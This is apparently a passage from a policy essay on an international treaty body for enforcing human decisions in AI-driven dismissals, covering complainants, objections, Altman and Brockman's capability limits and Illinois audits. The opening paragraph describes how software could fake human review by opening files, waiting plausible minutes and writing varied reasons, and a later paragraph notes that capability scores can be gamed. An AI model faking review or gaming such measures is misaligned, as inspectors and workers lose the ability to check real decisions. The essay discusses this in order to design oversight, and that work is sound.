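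A rule that requires a named human stays useful longer than a rule tied to what a model can do, since it applies equally to a simple scoring program and to the most capable AI. But the evidence that people are following the rule goes out of date. Inspectors can learn something today from how long a person spent on a file, but a later program could open files, wait a plausible few minutes and write different reasons for each. The treaty body would need to change its questions every year and ask for a fresh report whenever a large employer replaces the system that recommends dismissals. Companies could send the basic figures automatically, so the jurists could spend their time on the blind checks and the complaints.

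Making the rules takes time too. Convention 193 took three years to reach a vote and could not bind anyone before June 2027, even if two states had ratified it the next day. The usual ten-year wait before a state can withdraw protects workers from a government that changes its mind, but it would also keep any drafting mistake in force for a decade. The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 partly addresses this by letting members amend its detailed code without each state ratifying again, unless enough of them object. A treaty on AI could state the principle in its articles and put the tests for a real human decision in an annex that members could amend the same way.

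### Who would play the unions' part?

For dismissals, unions could play the same role they play now, since they have members in the workplace, lawyers, and a right to send comments to the ILO in Geneva. Many other limits on delegating decisions to AI protect people who have no such organisation. Someone who is refused a loan or parole may never find out that software made the decision, and has no colleagues to compare letters with. People therefore need notice of automated systems, of the kind Article 13 of Convention 193 requires, before they can complain.

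Several groups could fill part of the gap. Judges' and doctors' associations would notice if their members were signing decisions they had no time to read. Consumer groups and human rights organisations could collect cases, as FIDH already does in other fields. Employees of a company could report that its human reviewers were a pretence. Rival companies also have a motive to complain, because one that pays managers to read files loses money to one that doesn't. Rivals might be some of the treaty body's best-informed complainants, but they would also be the most self-interested, so the body would have to check their claims closely.

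If an independent evaluator such as METR could file complaints, it would probably lose the access that makes it useful, because companies are unlikely to open their systems to an organisation that might bring a case against them. It would be better to leave complaints to others and have evaluators give evidence when an inquiry asks for it.

The jailing of complainants in Myanmar showed that the treaty would have to protect people who complain. AI adds a less visible danger, because a company can use it to search its data for the people most likely to organise. De Stefano reads the data rules in Article 16 of Convention 193 as forbidding platforms to do this. Organisations should also be able to file complaints without naming the workers concerned.

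### The case for such a body, and the case against

The strongest argument for an international body is that it could give countries a shared definition of a human decision. Convention 193 requires "appropriate human involvement", while Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company could design one quick approval screen and claim that it satisfies both. If courts and inspectors in each country decide separately what counts as a human decision, companies will learn which countries have the weakest interpretation. A committee that published its interpretation every year, with the facts of real cases, would give courts and inspectors a common starting point. The treaty would have to give the committee the power to interpret it in writing, to avoid the dispute over this power that the ILO's experts have had with employers.

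The body would also build a public record, where a parliament considering a similar law could see which companies' human reviewers were only a formality and how inspectors found out. The body could leave enforcement to others, as often happens with ILO standards. For example, a retailer could refuse to use a delivery company that failed a blind check, which would hurt the company far more than a paragraph in an annual report.

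However, the body might be too slow to matter. ILO procedures have often taken many years to produce results. By the time the experts had commented, the Conference had held a hearing and a complaint had led to an inquiry, the company might have replaced the software twice. By then, the harm to workers from five years of mass dismissals could not be undone.

The more serious objection is that the body would have no power over the states and companies that matter most. The United States and China are home to the leading AI developers. Either could stay out, or join and then withhold money or evidence. At the ILO, the United States has withheld money and China has withheld evidence.

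For the dismissal rule, this objection is weaker than it looks. Under Article 24 of Convention 193, a ratifying state must apply the convention to platforms that operate in its territory, wherever they are based. An American delivery app would have to follow the rule in Lagos or Madrid even if the United States never ratified, and might find it simpler to use one procedure everywhere. The objection is much stronger for decisions that developers make inside their laboratories, such as how far to let AI systems build their successors. A country with no such laboratories can't regulate them, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is probably strongest in those laboratories.

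### Altman and Brockman's limits, and audits in Illinois

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal would measure ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

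This would limit what a system can do, whereas a delegation limit restricts what people let it decide. A system could meet one limit and break the other. The program in the invented example might be weak enough to pass any limit on ability and still dismiss thousands of people without a human decision, while a far more capable model could draft advice for a manager who makes the decision. A limit on ability has the advantages that there are few developers to watch and that it addresses dangers a signature on a letter doesn't.

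A single score is easier to compare than the quality of a manager's attention, but it has its own faults. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (2026) offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The measure in the dismissal example could also be gamed, since companies will improve whichever number the inspectors collect. An agreement between laboratories would also need outside reviewers to check the scores and the safeguards. If the developers chose those reviewers and could end their access, the arrangement would have the same weakness as METR's present one.

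Illinois has gone further than the laboratories by making audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The ILO's most frequent regular reports are due every three years.

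But the law covers only those who build the largest models, and the company that uses software to dismiss drivers may have bought it from a small supplier or written it itself. An Illinois auditor also can't settle what another government should accept as a human decision. An international committee could, and American auditors, courts and insurers that needed a definition could use the committee's even if the United States had ratified nothing.
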